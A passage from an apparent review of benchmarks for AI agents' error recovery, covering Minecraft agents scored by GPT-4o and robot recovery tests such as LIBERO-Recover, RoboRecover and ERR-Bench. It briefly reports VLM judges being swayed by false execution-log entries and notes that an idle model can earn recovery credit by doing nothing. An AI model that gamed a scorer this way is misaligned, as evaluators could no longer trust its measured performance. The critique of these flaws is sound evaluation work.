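This looks like a floor effect: when most scores are already zero, a harder setting can't lower them. How many are zero depends on the scale, and here the paper and its own prompt differ. The prompt's smallest nonzero score is 0.1, which gave the earlier minimum of 36% zeros for STEVE-1's creativity in simple mode. The paper instead describes five steps, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With those, the minimum is

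$$1 - \frac{0.064}{0.25} = 74\%.$$

A floor effect can't be the whole explanation, because the 6.4% average could still have halved, as error recognition did. Some of that 6.4% may be noise, since GPT-4o might occasionally give 0.1 or 0.2 for creativity regardless of what the agent does or how hard the task is. A tester could measure this by having GPT-4o score an agent that does nothing, like the one in Song and colleagues' comparison.

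Error recognition has a different problem in that its scores follow task progress almost exactly. Across the eight averages (four agents in two modes), the two scores have a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for creativity and task progress. Eight points are very few, and averages tend to correlate more strongly than single recordings. Still, an agent's progress score would have been enough to predict its error recognition score to within about a percentage point.

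The difference between creative and programmatic tasks supports the same conclusion. STEVE-1 scored lower for creative attempts on creative tasks (4.7%) than on programmatic ones (7.7%), even though creative tasks, which no script can check, usually give the agent more freedom. Its task progress was also lower on creative tasks (22.6%, compared with 38.4%), so its creativity score was about a fifth of its progress score in both groups. More freedom doesn't lead to creative attempts if the agent lacks the basic skills they require, such as building a wall.

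The scores may overlap because competent agents really are better at repairing mistakes, and a successful repair also adds to task progress. The overlap may also come from a halo effect, in which GPT-4o's overall impression of the recording influences all six scores. Scoring every dimension in one response, as GPT-4o does here, makes this effect more likely. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge consider one criterion at a time in its main tests to avoid the problem.

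A high correlation between dimensions doesn't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that model judges' scores for different essay qualities had raw correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good essays were good in several ways. After correcting for this, the average correlation was 0.26, higher than for one group of trained human raters and about the same as for another. Nobody has made this correction for MCU, so the real overlap between repair and competence could be anywhere from modest to nearly complete.

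### What model judges miss in videos

To credit a repair, a judge has to see the error and then the correction, and both may be brief. At AutoEval's rate of one image every 1.5 seconds, a block that is out of place for half a second has a one in three chance of appearing in an image.

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions about brief events, such as how often something happened or which way it moved. In a hand-timed sample, 88% of the events lasted a second or less. The best model answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while people answered 84.3% of a smaller sample correctly. On videos of games, the figures were 39% and 67%. The scoring was strict, since a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose it under every ordering of the options.

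More images helped some models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at one image per second and 38.3% at five, but slightly less at eight and sixteen. The open models tested did poorly even when the images contained enough evidence to answer. On questions the researchers had checked by hand for this, these models were right only 21% to 32% of the time. Sampling more of a Minecraft recording would therefore probably find some missed repairs, but far from all of them.

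Long recordings are harder still. In *Moment-Video*, the best model's accuracy dropped below 5% for videos longer than three minutes, although there were few of these. In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers about 100-hour video collections. The best judges were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mining a diamond from scratch often takes hours, so a judge of long-horizon play would face the same difficulty.

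A judge can also see the relevant moment and misread it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gave 13 model judges 2,197 recordings of robots and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on exact contact between parts.

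The researchers read the reasoning of one judge, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it tended to mark doubtful cases as successes. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reported seeing the apple in the bowl. The researchers did not count how often this happened. Other judges tend to make the opposite mistake. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots and missed about a third of the successes, but accepted only 10% of the failures.

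For MCU, a judge's bias towards success could lower the error recognition score. If the judge wrongly records that the snow golem came to life, it identifies no error and has no repair to credit, so it may give the agent a zero.

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, asked three recent models whether a robot was moving towards its goal or away from it. The models were right on 87% to 95% of clips in which the robot was making progress, but on 78% to 89% of clips in which it was losing ground. Adding a false log entry saying that the robot was advancing made the models change correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral entry did. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect, which suggests that MCU's instruction to ignore on-screen text is worth having.

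Different judges also make different mistakes. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues found that, on average across pairs of judges, both judges were wrong on only 28% of the recordings that at least one got wrong. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 16 models that rated the physical realism of generated videos. When every model used the same four categories, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.24. It rose to 0.32 when the researchers adapted the categories to what each model could tell apart. So if a tester replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones, even with the same six headings.

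Training a special judge has had mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 12,000 videos, which raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.72, higher than any of the 29 existing judges they compared it with. The judge trained in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of one type of robot, but it was no better than its starting model on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. In *FailBench*, all five specially trained judges did worse than their starting models, though two of them only slightly. A judge trained on GROOT and STEVE-1 would need new validation before use on a very different agent.

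### Checks for a tester

The most useful change would be to count opportunities before scoring anything. The judge could first list each error, when it happened and whether the agent could still have repaired it, and only then look for repairs. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, already works in this order. Its judge counts the "opportunities" on each dimension, such as the separate goals in a task, and then the problems among them. (Tests that start from a known failure avoid the issue, since every attempt contains an opportunity.)

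MCU's game logs can supply part of the list. When the logs show a death, or an inventory that didn't change after a crafting attempt, the tester could give the judge extra images from around that moment. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), images from around each event raised the share of ball-bounce counts that were exactly correct from 19.5% to 68.6%. Silent errors like the failed golem would still need a judge, or a script that checks for the expected result.

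The tester should then publish the conditional score with the number of opportunities and a confidence interval. In the hypothetical example, 10 repairs out of 40 give 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. With 100 out of 400, the interval narrows to 21% to 29%. Errors in the same recording are not independent, so if one recording can contain several, the tester should compute the interval by resampling whole recordings, as Zhao and Yang do with robot episodes.

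A second judge, preferably from a different company, would show which scores depend on the model. Raw agreement is a poor measure here. If two judges each gave zero for creativity to a random 90% of recordings, they would agree on whether to give zero 82% of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a game-testing benchmark on which the automatic verdicts matched human ones 87.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.66. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) calculated kappa between several model judges of robot videos and used the consensus of two that agreed moderately well.

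A vote among judges adds little. In *FailBench*, a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. It is more useful to have a person check the recordings on which the judges disagree. The tester should also check some recordings on which they agree, since all eleven judges that didn't answer "failure" almost every time misjudged the same 59 robot recordings. The tester can also try the judge on recordings with a known answer. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) does this with simulated worlds, and in Minecraft a person could make mistakes on purpose, repair half of them and see which ones the judge finds.

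Finally, the tester should have the judge score people. CraftJarvis already has recordings of people playing, and AutoEval could score them on the same scale as the agents. The players should start with the same inventory and get the same instruction as the agent. It would also help to record a second group and ask them to be inventive. If the first group scored 10% for creative attempts and the second 60%, STEVE-1's 6.4% would mostly reflect what the task asked for. If both groups scored 60%, STEVE-1's low score would reflect a real deficit.

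## Recovery tests for models that output robot motions

A tester can guarantee a chance to recover by starting the robot just after something has gone wrong, and can then give all models the same errors. Several research groups built such tests for robots in 2026, partly because the ordinary tests had become too easy. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that reported success rates for VLAs exceed 95% on standard benchmarks, though these rates may hide weaknesses.

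Liu and colleagues released LIBERO-Recover in September 2026. It takes its tasks from LIBERO, where a simulated arm does jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. Hugging Face's documentation page *LIBERO* lists 130 tasks in five suites, from handling a single object to jobs with several steps. LIBERO-Recover keeps the instructions and goals of these tasks but starts the arm in a failure state.

### What counts as a failure

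Liu and colleagues define a failure state as one that results from the robot's own action and in which simply carrying on won't finish the task. If a robot knocks a bowl out of its gripper's path while reaching for it, that is a failure, but if the bowl slides only a centimetre and the same motion still picks it up, that is ordinary variation. If a tester moves the bowl, the state doesn't qualify, however much harder the task becomes.

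Whether a robot can succeed by carrying on from a given state depends on its policy. A state that causes one model to fail may be ordinary variation for another, so any collection of failures reflects the models that produced it.

### Collecting failures from the models' own runs

Liu and colleagues ran six models on the 130 tasks from the normal starting positions, without moving objects or interfering with the arm. Four were VLAs (π0, π0.5, OpenVLA and GR00T) and two were world action models (Wan-Policy and Cosmos-Policy). Qwen3.5-27B, a VLM, then identified the time of the first failure in each run's video to a tenth of a second, and software retrieved the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator.

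The VLM also assigned each failure to one of four levels and wrote down the smallest correction that would let the task resume.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action retry | Repeat the failed action | Grasp again at an object that has not moved |
| 2. Action adaptation | Change the action to suit the new situation | Pick up an orange juice container that has fallen on its side |
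| 3. Object state recovery | Restore the object before resuming the task | Reposition a bowl that a failed grasp has displaced |
| 4. Environmental recovery | Restore something that the task does not involve | Move a bowl that blocks the way to a wine bottle |

Four people with experience operating robots reviewed these labels and checked from the video that each proposed correction was physically possible. People carried out recoveries in 413 scenarios, which Liu and colleagues kept out of the test and used as training data. They then ran models trained on these recoveries on the ordinary tasks to collect more failures. The test has 2,178 scenarios, with the fewest at the higher levels. The reviewers may have missed some scenarios where recovery is impossible, most likely at level four, where the correction takes the most steps.

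For each run, the software restores the saved scene and shifts the loose objects by up to 2 cm. The model gets the original instruction and 520 control steps, or 26 seconds, to finish the task. It makes ten attempts at each scenario, five with the gripper open and five with it fully closed. The testers added the closed gripper, which makes the test a little less natural because it may not match the actual failure. In the standard test, the model has no record of what went wrong and has to work it out from the current images.

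### Three ways to score recovery

The Recovery Success Rate (RSR) is the share of attempts that end with the original task complete:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[G(s_T^i, l_i) = 1\right].$$

This is a strict measure. A robot that picks up the fallen container but then misses the basket gets nothing.

Recovery Degradation (RD) compares performance before and after the failure:

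$$\text{RD} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{post}} + \epsilon}{M_{\text{pre}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, the six models' average success rate was 15.0% before the failure and 6.7% after it, so

$$\text{RD} \approx 1 - \frac{6.7}{15.0} = 0.55.$$

The models lost about 55% of what ability they had. On the same measure, they lost 87% on the object tasks, 89% on the goal tasks and 99% on the long suite, LIBERO-100. (Liu and colleagues print the object and goal figures the other way round, but their success rates give these values.)

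The 15.0% is surprisingly low for models that usually succeed from a normal start. Liu and colleagues illustrate the measure with one failed run, which they restarted from states saved every 20 control steps. The model could finish the task from the early states but not from the later ones. If they calculated the averages in a similar way, many runs must already have been going wrong before the moment the VLM marked as the failure. RD would then understate the damage, because its "before" figure would include some of it.

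Recovery Consistency (RC) measures how evenly a model recovers across tasks. If $R_k$ is its recovery rate on task $k$, then

$$\text{RC} = 1 - \text{Std}_k(R_k).$$

A model that never recovers gets a perfect RC of 1, so RC means little without the RSR, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The world action models Cosmos-Predict2-Policy and Wan2-Policy had the highest RC, at 0.88 and 0.87. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to predict how actions change a scene makes recovery more stable. But these two models also had the lowest recovery rates, and rates close to zero have little room to vary.

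### Scores before and after a failure

Liu and colleagues give both ordinary and recovery success rates for two of the models.

| Task suite | OpenVLA-OFT, normal start | OpenVLA-OFT, after failure | GR00T N1.5, normal start | GR00T N1.5, after failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 15.6% | 92.0% | 5.7% |
| Object | 98.4% | 32.6% | 92.0% | 26.0% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 24.6% | 86.0% | 26.3% |
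| LIBERO-100 | 94.5% | 19.3% | 76.0% | 13.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT beats GR00T by 12 percentage points on the ordinary goal tasks but does slightly worse than GR00T on the same tasks after a failure. Success on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor predictor of which model recovers better, at least when the models are fairly close.

Success also falls as the repairs get harder. These are the recovery rates for all six models, averaged over the four suites with equal weight.

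| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.4% | 26.4% | 14.2% | 5.1% |
| π0 | 46.8% | 23.9% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| π0-FAST | 40.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Wan2-Policy | 17.8% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15.2% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 0.0% |

On LIBERO-100, all six models scored 0.0% at level four. Wan2-Policy had the highest level-four score on any suite, 12.4% on the spatial tasks. Even at level one, where the robot only has to repeat an action it has practised, no model averaged 50%. Some of the level-one failures may have occurred because the testers had shifted the objects, or because the gripper was closed and the model had to open it before grasping the object.

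Small differences between models may be unreliable. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical scores in 7 of the 16 combinations of suite and level, and six of these scores are above zero. Two separately trained models would rarely match to a tenth of a percentage point this often, so the published scores may contain a copying error. Liu and colleagues also report an average recovery rate of 20.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, but its four suite scores average 23.0%. Errors of this size are too small to explain the steep decline across levels.

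Liu and colleagues rebuilt all six models on Qwen language models and trained them on the same LIBERO data. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores listed under the original model names are for the rebuilt versions. The π0 that Physical Intelligence released might recover better or worse. Giving the rebuilt models a picture of the starting scene, or having them check the camera more often, raised their recovery rates somewhat.

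### Whose failures the test contains

LIBERO-Recover pools failures from several models, so a model may be tested on its own failures as well as those of others. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its test has 2,000 scenarios, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In each scenario, software replays the recorded actions up to the point of failure, then hands control to the model under test. The replay should leave the gripper and the objects within 2 mm of their original positions.

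In RoboTwin, every failure comes from one of four models. All four did badly on their own failures.

| Source of the failures | Recovery by the same model | Best recovery by another model |
|---|---:|---:|
| X-VLA | 17.8% | 58.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 19.8% | 70.3% |
| SmolVLA | 17.3% | 61.5% |
| π0.5 | 15.2% | 67.3% |

Most of these states were therefore recoverable, but not by the model that had got into them. How Li and colleagues chose the scenarios exaggerates this difference. They took failures from runs that had ended badly and discarded any deviation that the model later corrected. Each model is therefore tested on states in which it has already failed at least once, while the other models have not tried them before.

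Testing models on scenarios taken from their own failures puts them at a disadvantage in the overall ranking. SmolVLA supplied 83 of the 200 RoboTwin test scenarios. The published rates imply that it recovered in about 33% of all scenarios, but in about 44% of the 117 that came from other models. The leader, LingBot-VA, supplied none and scored 59.5% overall and about 59% on those 117, so it still beats SmolVLA, but by about 15 points instead of 26. Liu and colleagues don't break their results down by source, so nobody can make this correction for LIBERO-Recover. A tester could avoid the problem by excluding each model's own failures from its score, or by collecting failures only from models that are not in the comparison.

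Recovery rates are much higher in the LIBERO half of *RoboRecover* than in LIBERO-Recover. All six models succeeded at least 85% of the time from a normal start, and the best at recovery, π0.5, recovered in 64.4% of attempts. UnifoLM, which did best from a normal start with 98.8%, recovered in 48.0%. The two tests used different models, but the choice of scenarios probably explains more of the gap. Li and colleagues gave four models five attempts each at every candidate scenario and kept only those with between 2 and 18 successes out of 20. This shows that recovery is possible in each scenario, which LIBERO-Recover doesn't do, but it also removes the hardest failures. The 64.4% score is therefore a poor guide to how often π0.5 would recover from failures that hadn't been filtered this way.

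Only 42 of the 200 LIBERO test scenarios are natural failures, because the models seldom failed in LIBERO. Another 127 come from runs in which software added random errors to the robot's movements for the first 150 steps. People created the remaining 31 by steering the arm into trouble.

Success rates also depend on exactly when the test starts. When Li and colleagues started π0.5 just 30 steps before the chosen point, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. If an annotator or VLM consistently marked failures a second or two late, it would lower every model's measured success rate.

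### Failures made to order

Harvesting failures is slow when models rarely fail, so some testers create the failures themselves. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) interrupts a LIBERO run and moves the gripper by 4 to 10 cm, shifts an object by 1 to 6 cm, or lays the object on its side. It applies the same disturbances at the same moments to every method. *EgoRecovery* (2026) uses a physical robot and sets up failures by hand, such as a disk that has missed its groove or a cube that has not landed on the stack. These tests are easy to repeat and control, but the tester has to guess which errors robots make.

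An injected error also may not be an error in every task. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery by holding a robot's gripper open for about a second as it starts to grasp. In the standard RoboTwin scenes, π0.5 averaged 27.4% over ten tasks without the disturbance and 15.0% with it. Most of the remaining success came from opening a laptop (64%) and pressing a stapler (58%), which presumably don't need a firm grip. On the other eight tasks, π0.5's average fell from about 20% to 3.5%, so the overall average greatly understates the damage where the robot had to hold something.

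FSR-Bench, from Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, is a compromise between harvested and invented failures. Xiao and colleagues first ran ordinary models on tasks for two-armed robots and measured how far the gripper was from the object when it closed, or how far the object was from its target when the gripper opened. They fitted probability distributions to these errors for each stage of a task. The test draws a new error from the distribution, applies it during a run and uses the scene that the simulated physics produces as the starting point. This method can generate unlimited new failures of realistic size, but a distribution of distances and angles can't represent errors such as picking up the wrong object.

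The benchmark has 36 types of failure across five tasks. The 21 easy ones, such as a missed grasp or a slightly misplaced object, usually need a single correction. The 15 hard ones need several steps or both arms. In one, the robot has to place two shoes, but the first is already facing the wrong way when it fails to place the second.

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| π0 | 38.8% | 15.8% |
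| π0-FAST | 24.4% | 4.6% |
| RDT-1B | 21.8% | 2.6% |

A robot passes FSR-Bench when it reaches a recovery target, such as a firm grasp, even if it doesn't finish the task. This criterion is more lenient than LIBERO-Recover's RSR, and the models had also trained on 50 example corrections for each type of failure. Their low scores are therefore more worrying than they look, especially on the hard failures.

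Failures labeled "hard" weren't harder to recover from in every task, though. When putting bread in a skillet, π0 recovered from 32% of the hard failures and only 25% of the easy ones. Time limits may partly explain this, since the model gets more time after hard failures in every task (250 steps rather than 200 for the skillet). In *RoboRecover*, LingBot-VA recovered from 86% of wrong positions while approaching an object but only 22% while placing one, so the same kind of error can be easy or hard to recover from depending on when it occurs.

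With added software that checks the geometry of the scene and specifies which correction to make, π0's score rose from 38.8% to 57.2% on easy failures and from 15.8% to 21.2% on hard ones. Part of π0's difficulty was therefore in choosing the correction, but even with this help it did not recover from most hard failures.

### Counting recoveries in ordinary runs

The alternative is to let the robot work normally and count what it does after each error. Yu and Qiu (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, using the SO-101, a cheap physical arm whose loose joints and imprecise motors cause plenty of errors. They trained four models on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each model attempted each task 20 times, for 320 runs.

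The recovery rate is the number of successful recoveries divided by the number of opportunities. A recovery is successful if the robot returns to a valid state and continues, even if it doesn't finish the task. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts, assuming the opportunities are independent.

| Model | Recoveries / opportunities | Recovery rate | 95% interval | Task success |
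|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 8 / 26 | 30.77% | 17% to 50% | 56.25% |
| Wall-X | 8 / 39 | 20.51% | 11% to 36% | 51.25% |
| ACT | 2 / 31 | 6.45% | 2% to 21% | 33.75% |
| SmolVLA | 1 / 31 | 3.23% | 1% to 16% | 32.50% |

ACT, which learns only by copying demonstrations and has no language training, recovered twice, both times while putting the pen in the holder. One more recovery would have raised its rate to almost 10%. The data don't show a clear difference in recovery rate between ACT and SmolVLA, or between π0.5 and Wall-X, but π0.5 and Wall-X probably do recover more often than ACT and SmolVLA.

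Each model also faced a different test, because it made different errors. Colour sorting produced 39 of the opportunities, 16 for Wall-X and 8 for π0.5, and only one of the 39 led to a recovery. Without colour sorting, Wall-X's recovery rate would be 35% and π0.5's would be 44%. The ranking stays the same, but a model could easily rank lower because its errors happened in a task where no model recovers. A very good model can also get a high rate from a tiny sample if it makes only a few easily repaired errors. For example, π0.5 recovered in its only opportunity on the simple pen task.

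It can also be hard to decide what counts as a recovery opportunity. Yu and Qiu's definition includes every failure event, yet they recorded only 7 opportunities in ACT's 20 colour-sorting runs, all of which failed, so they must have applied a narrower rule in practice. If each failed run had counted as at least one opportunity, ACT's overall recovery rate would have been at most 2 out of 44, or 4.5%. With a saved failure state, the tester decides what counts as an opportunity before any model runs, and the same decision applies to every model.

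An advantage of ordinary runs over saved states is that the robot reaches the error through its own actions, often in the middle of a planned sequence, and has to notice that the sequence no longer fits. A model that starts in a saved state has no such plan to abandon. This may be why the models that Liu and colleagues trained on recoveries from saved failures improved on LIBERO-Recover but hardly at all on ordinary LIBERO.

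Small sample size is a solvable problem. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI agents that control robots directly, analyses 9,923 failed actions from a single benchmark, RoboDojo. If those failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a recovery rate would extend no more than about one percentage point either side. Failures in the same run are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A larger sample also doesn't make the test the same for every agent, because each agent still faces only its own errors.

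## Recovery tests for models that plan with skills

Planners use other software to control movement, so their failed recoveries reveal more about the model's perception and decisions than a VLA's do. Tests of planners also include large commercial models, the best of which score much higher than any agent in MCU.

### Building an error into the task

The saved situations that Wang and colleagues used belong to a benchmark called ERR-Bench. To make one, a language model chooses some household objects, writes an instruction and plans a sequence of actions that contains a deliberate mistake and its correction:

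$$(a_0, \ldots, a_k, a_{\text{error}}, a_{\text{recovery}}, a_{k+1}, \ldots, a_{n-1}).$$

In one task, the robot has to put a Rubik's cube in a wooden box and a knife in a steamer. The sequence also includes picking up an unrelated candlestick and putting it back on the table. Software runs the whole sequence in the RoboTwin simulator and discards any task it can't complete. It saves the scene right after the mistake, and the test starts there.

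ERR-Bench has 1,503 saved scenes, or snapshots, each from a different task. A third come from the start of a task, a third from partway through, and a third from just after an error. These last 501 snapshots cover three types of error, with 167 of each. In a manipulation error, the robot has picked up the wrong object or put one in the wrong place. In an occlusion, the arm blocks the camera's view of the table. With a missing target, an object or container that the instruction mentions isn't there, and the model should do the rest of the task and stop.

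The model receives the camera image, the instruction and the history of its own actions. After each action, it also receives feedback on whether the software could carry out the command and has sent it, but not on whether the task is going well. Errors that this feedback misses are called silent errors, and the model has to detect them from the next image. A small program written for each task, called a checker, compares the objects' positions with the goal, but the model never receives its results.

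### From repair to clean completion

For each run $i$, the checker determines whether the model completed every subtask ($s_i = 1$) and what share of the subtasks it completed ($m_i/M_i$). It also determines whether the model avoided new mistakes, meaning that it never grasped an irrelevant object or misplaced one ($p_i = 1$), and whether it ended the run by calling "done" ($d_i = 1$). The four general scores are averages over $N$ runs:

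$$\text{Success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum s_i, \qquad \text{Progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{m_i}{M_i},$$

$$\text{No-penalty rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum p_i, \qquad \text{Strict success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum s_i\, p_i\, d_i.$$

Two more scores use only the 501 runs that start from an error. The Recovery Rate is the share of these runs in which the model corrects the original error, whatever it does afterwards. The Recovery SSR is the strict success rate over the same runs, so the model has to repair the error, finish the rest of the task, make no new mistake and then stop.

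| Model | Manipulation | Occlusion | Missing target | Recovery Rate | Recovery SSR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.54% | 85.63% | 56.89% | 57.69% | 26.55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.92% | 53.29% | 55.09% | 49.10% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 23.35% | 37.13% | 51.50% | 37.33% | 6.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.34% | 37.13% | 37.72% | 35.73% | 10.98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.56% | 0.00% | 65.27% | 28.94% | 1.60% |
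| Qwen3-VL-2B | 16.17% | 0.00% | 64.67% | 26.95% | 0.40% |

Every model scores far lower on Recovery SSR than on Recovery Rate, mostly because the models struggle to complete any of these tasks cleanly, even when nothing has gone wrong. Qwen3.8-Max achieved strict success in 27.5% of runs from the 1,002 snapshots without an error, and in 26.55% of runs after an error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 17.3% and 11.78%. Qwen3.8-Max finished 55% of all tasks, but about half of those runs failed the strict standard because the model made a mistake on the way or did not end the run properly.

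The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a repair. For a manipulation error, the model has to undo the wrong placement or grasp. Qwen3.8-Max did this in 51 of 167 runs and achieved strict success in 43. For an occlusion, the model has to call the "home" skill as its next action, which moves the arm out of the way. Qwen3.8-Max did this in 143 runs and achieved strict success in 73. The occlusion score is therefore high partly because the repair is a single step, after which the model still has to complete the rest of the task.

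The prompt tells the model to use "home" during an occlusion, so a model that scores zero has either not recognised that the arm is blocking the view or not connected this with the instruction. RoboBrain2.5-8B, a model made for robots, showed the same weakness on a physical robot, calling "home" in only 4 of 45 occlusions.

Every model could think for at most 500 tokens (word fragments), or fewer than 400 words of English, before each action. This treats them equally but probably holds back the ones that normally reason at length, particularly since half the tasks have more than ten subtasks. Qwen3.8-Max left out the required action call in 744 turns, possibly because it ran into the limit. It usually produced a valid call later in the run, but the wasted turns may have used up part of its allowance. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with a higher limit, so the large models' scores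 may be too low by an unknown amount.

### Credit for doing nothing

In the missing-target column, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-2B score about 65%, higher than Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet they almost never finish a task from these states. Qwen3-VL-2B achieved strict success in none of its 167 missing-target runs.

A model could get this result by doing very little. Wang and colleagues count manipulation and missing-target errors as corrected when the checker "no longer detects the erroneous object relation" from the starting state. If the robot has put an object in the wrong container because the right one is missing, an idle model fails, because the object stays where it is. But in their physical test of a missing target, the robot is told to put fruit in a tray and bottles on a plate, there are no bottles, and nothing is in the wrong place. If the simulated test contains similar scenes,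 the checker has no wrong relation to detect, and a model that does nothing gets full credit for a recovery.

The scores fit this explanation. Among the ten existing models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that made more progress tended to recover better from manipulation errors (correlation 0.90) but, if anything, slightly worse from missing targets (−0.37). The version of their own 2-billion-parameter model with the highest missing-target score, 67.66%, also made little progress.

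Qwen3-VL-2B is also often idle. It produced a malformed action call in 1,351 of its 1,503 runs, and in only 404 of these did it change anything in the scene afterwards. It may have moved something before the malformed call, so the number of completely idle runs is unknown. (Its progress score of 40% is no proof of activity either, because many snapshots come from partway through a task and may already contain completed subtasks.)

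This doesn't prove that idle runs earned the credit. A tester could check by measuring the missing-target score of an agent that calls "done" immediately. The physical version of the test already has a better rule, which requires the robot to place the fruit, not keep reaching for the absent bottle, and stop.

Leaving out missing targets makes the difference between large and small models much clearer. The other two recovery rates average 58% for Qwen3.8-Max, 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11% for InternVL3.5-8B and 8% for Qwen3-VL-2B.

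### When the world changes during the task

In ERR-Bench, the error has already happened when the model takes over. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) introduces RoboGraphBench, which instead intervenes while the agent is working. It has 84 scenes, 57 on tabletops and 27 indoors, with jobs such as sorting cosmetics into drawers or loading a fridge. Each scene has one undisturbed version and six others, each with a different intervention, making 588 episodes.

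In the main test, instead of pictures, the agent receives a list of currently visible objects with facts such as "open" or "inside the drawer". Objects in closed drawers or behind other objects are not on the list until the agent uncovers them. The agent chooses one action at a time, such as opening a container or grabbing an object, and has up to 100 steps. The shortest solution takes about 22 steps on average.

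An intervention occurs when the agent reaches a certain point, such as putting an object in the right place. The table gives the results for all 15 models together, with the tabletop figure before the indoor one. The change in success is in percentage points, relative to the undisturbed version.

| Intervention | Change in success | Recovery rate | Steps to recover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An action has no effect, and the agent gets a failure message | −1.9 / −0.7 | 26.4% / 28.0% | 35.8 / 37.1 |
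| An object returns to an earlier state, such as a drawer that closes again | +0.1 / −1.0 | 33.7% / 31.0% | 22.6 / 28.1 |
| A correctly placed object moves back to a neutral surface | −2.7 / −1.5 | 28.9% / 30.6% | 30.3 / 29.5 |
| A correctly stored object moves to a wrong container | +0.9 / −1.0 | 31.5% / 32.0% | 32.4 / 30.5 |
| An object that the agent needs ends up behind another one | −10.4 / −4.4 | 27.6% / 34.3% | 27.5 / 23.9 |
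| The goal grows to include another object | −4.3 / −1.2 | 41.0% / 43.3% | 19.4 / 24.0 |

Hiding an object lowers success the most, because the agent has to search for it as well as put it back. The table understates the effect, since the object was actually hidden in only 518 of 855 tabletop episodes and 108 of 405 indoor ones. If the other episodes were unaffected, success fell by about 17 points in the episodes where it was hidden, both on tabletops and indoors.

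Wang and Li define the intervention recovery rate as the share of interventions that an agent detects and recovers from. The rate varies greatly between models.

| Model | Success, tabletop | Recovery, tabletop | Success, indoor | Recovery, indoor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 82.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.7% | 63.4% | 42.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.6% | 57.4% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
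| GPT-5.4 | 23.1% | 25.1% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.3% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 recovers about three times as often as GPT-5.4 on tabletop tasks, even though they are successive versions from the same company. Almost half of GPT-5.4's tabletop actions needlessly repeated something it had already tried, and it ran out of steps in more than half of its episodes.

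### A recovery rate that follows success

Each model's recovery rate is almost identical to its overall success rate, with an average difference of one percentage point and a maximum of 3.1 across all 15 models and both settings. The published counts suggest a simpler explanation for this than good planners also being good at recovering.

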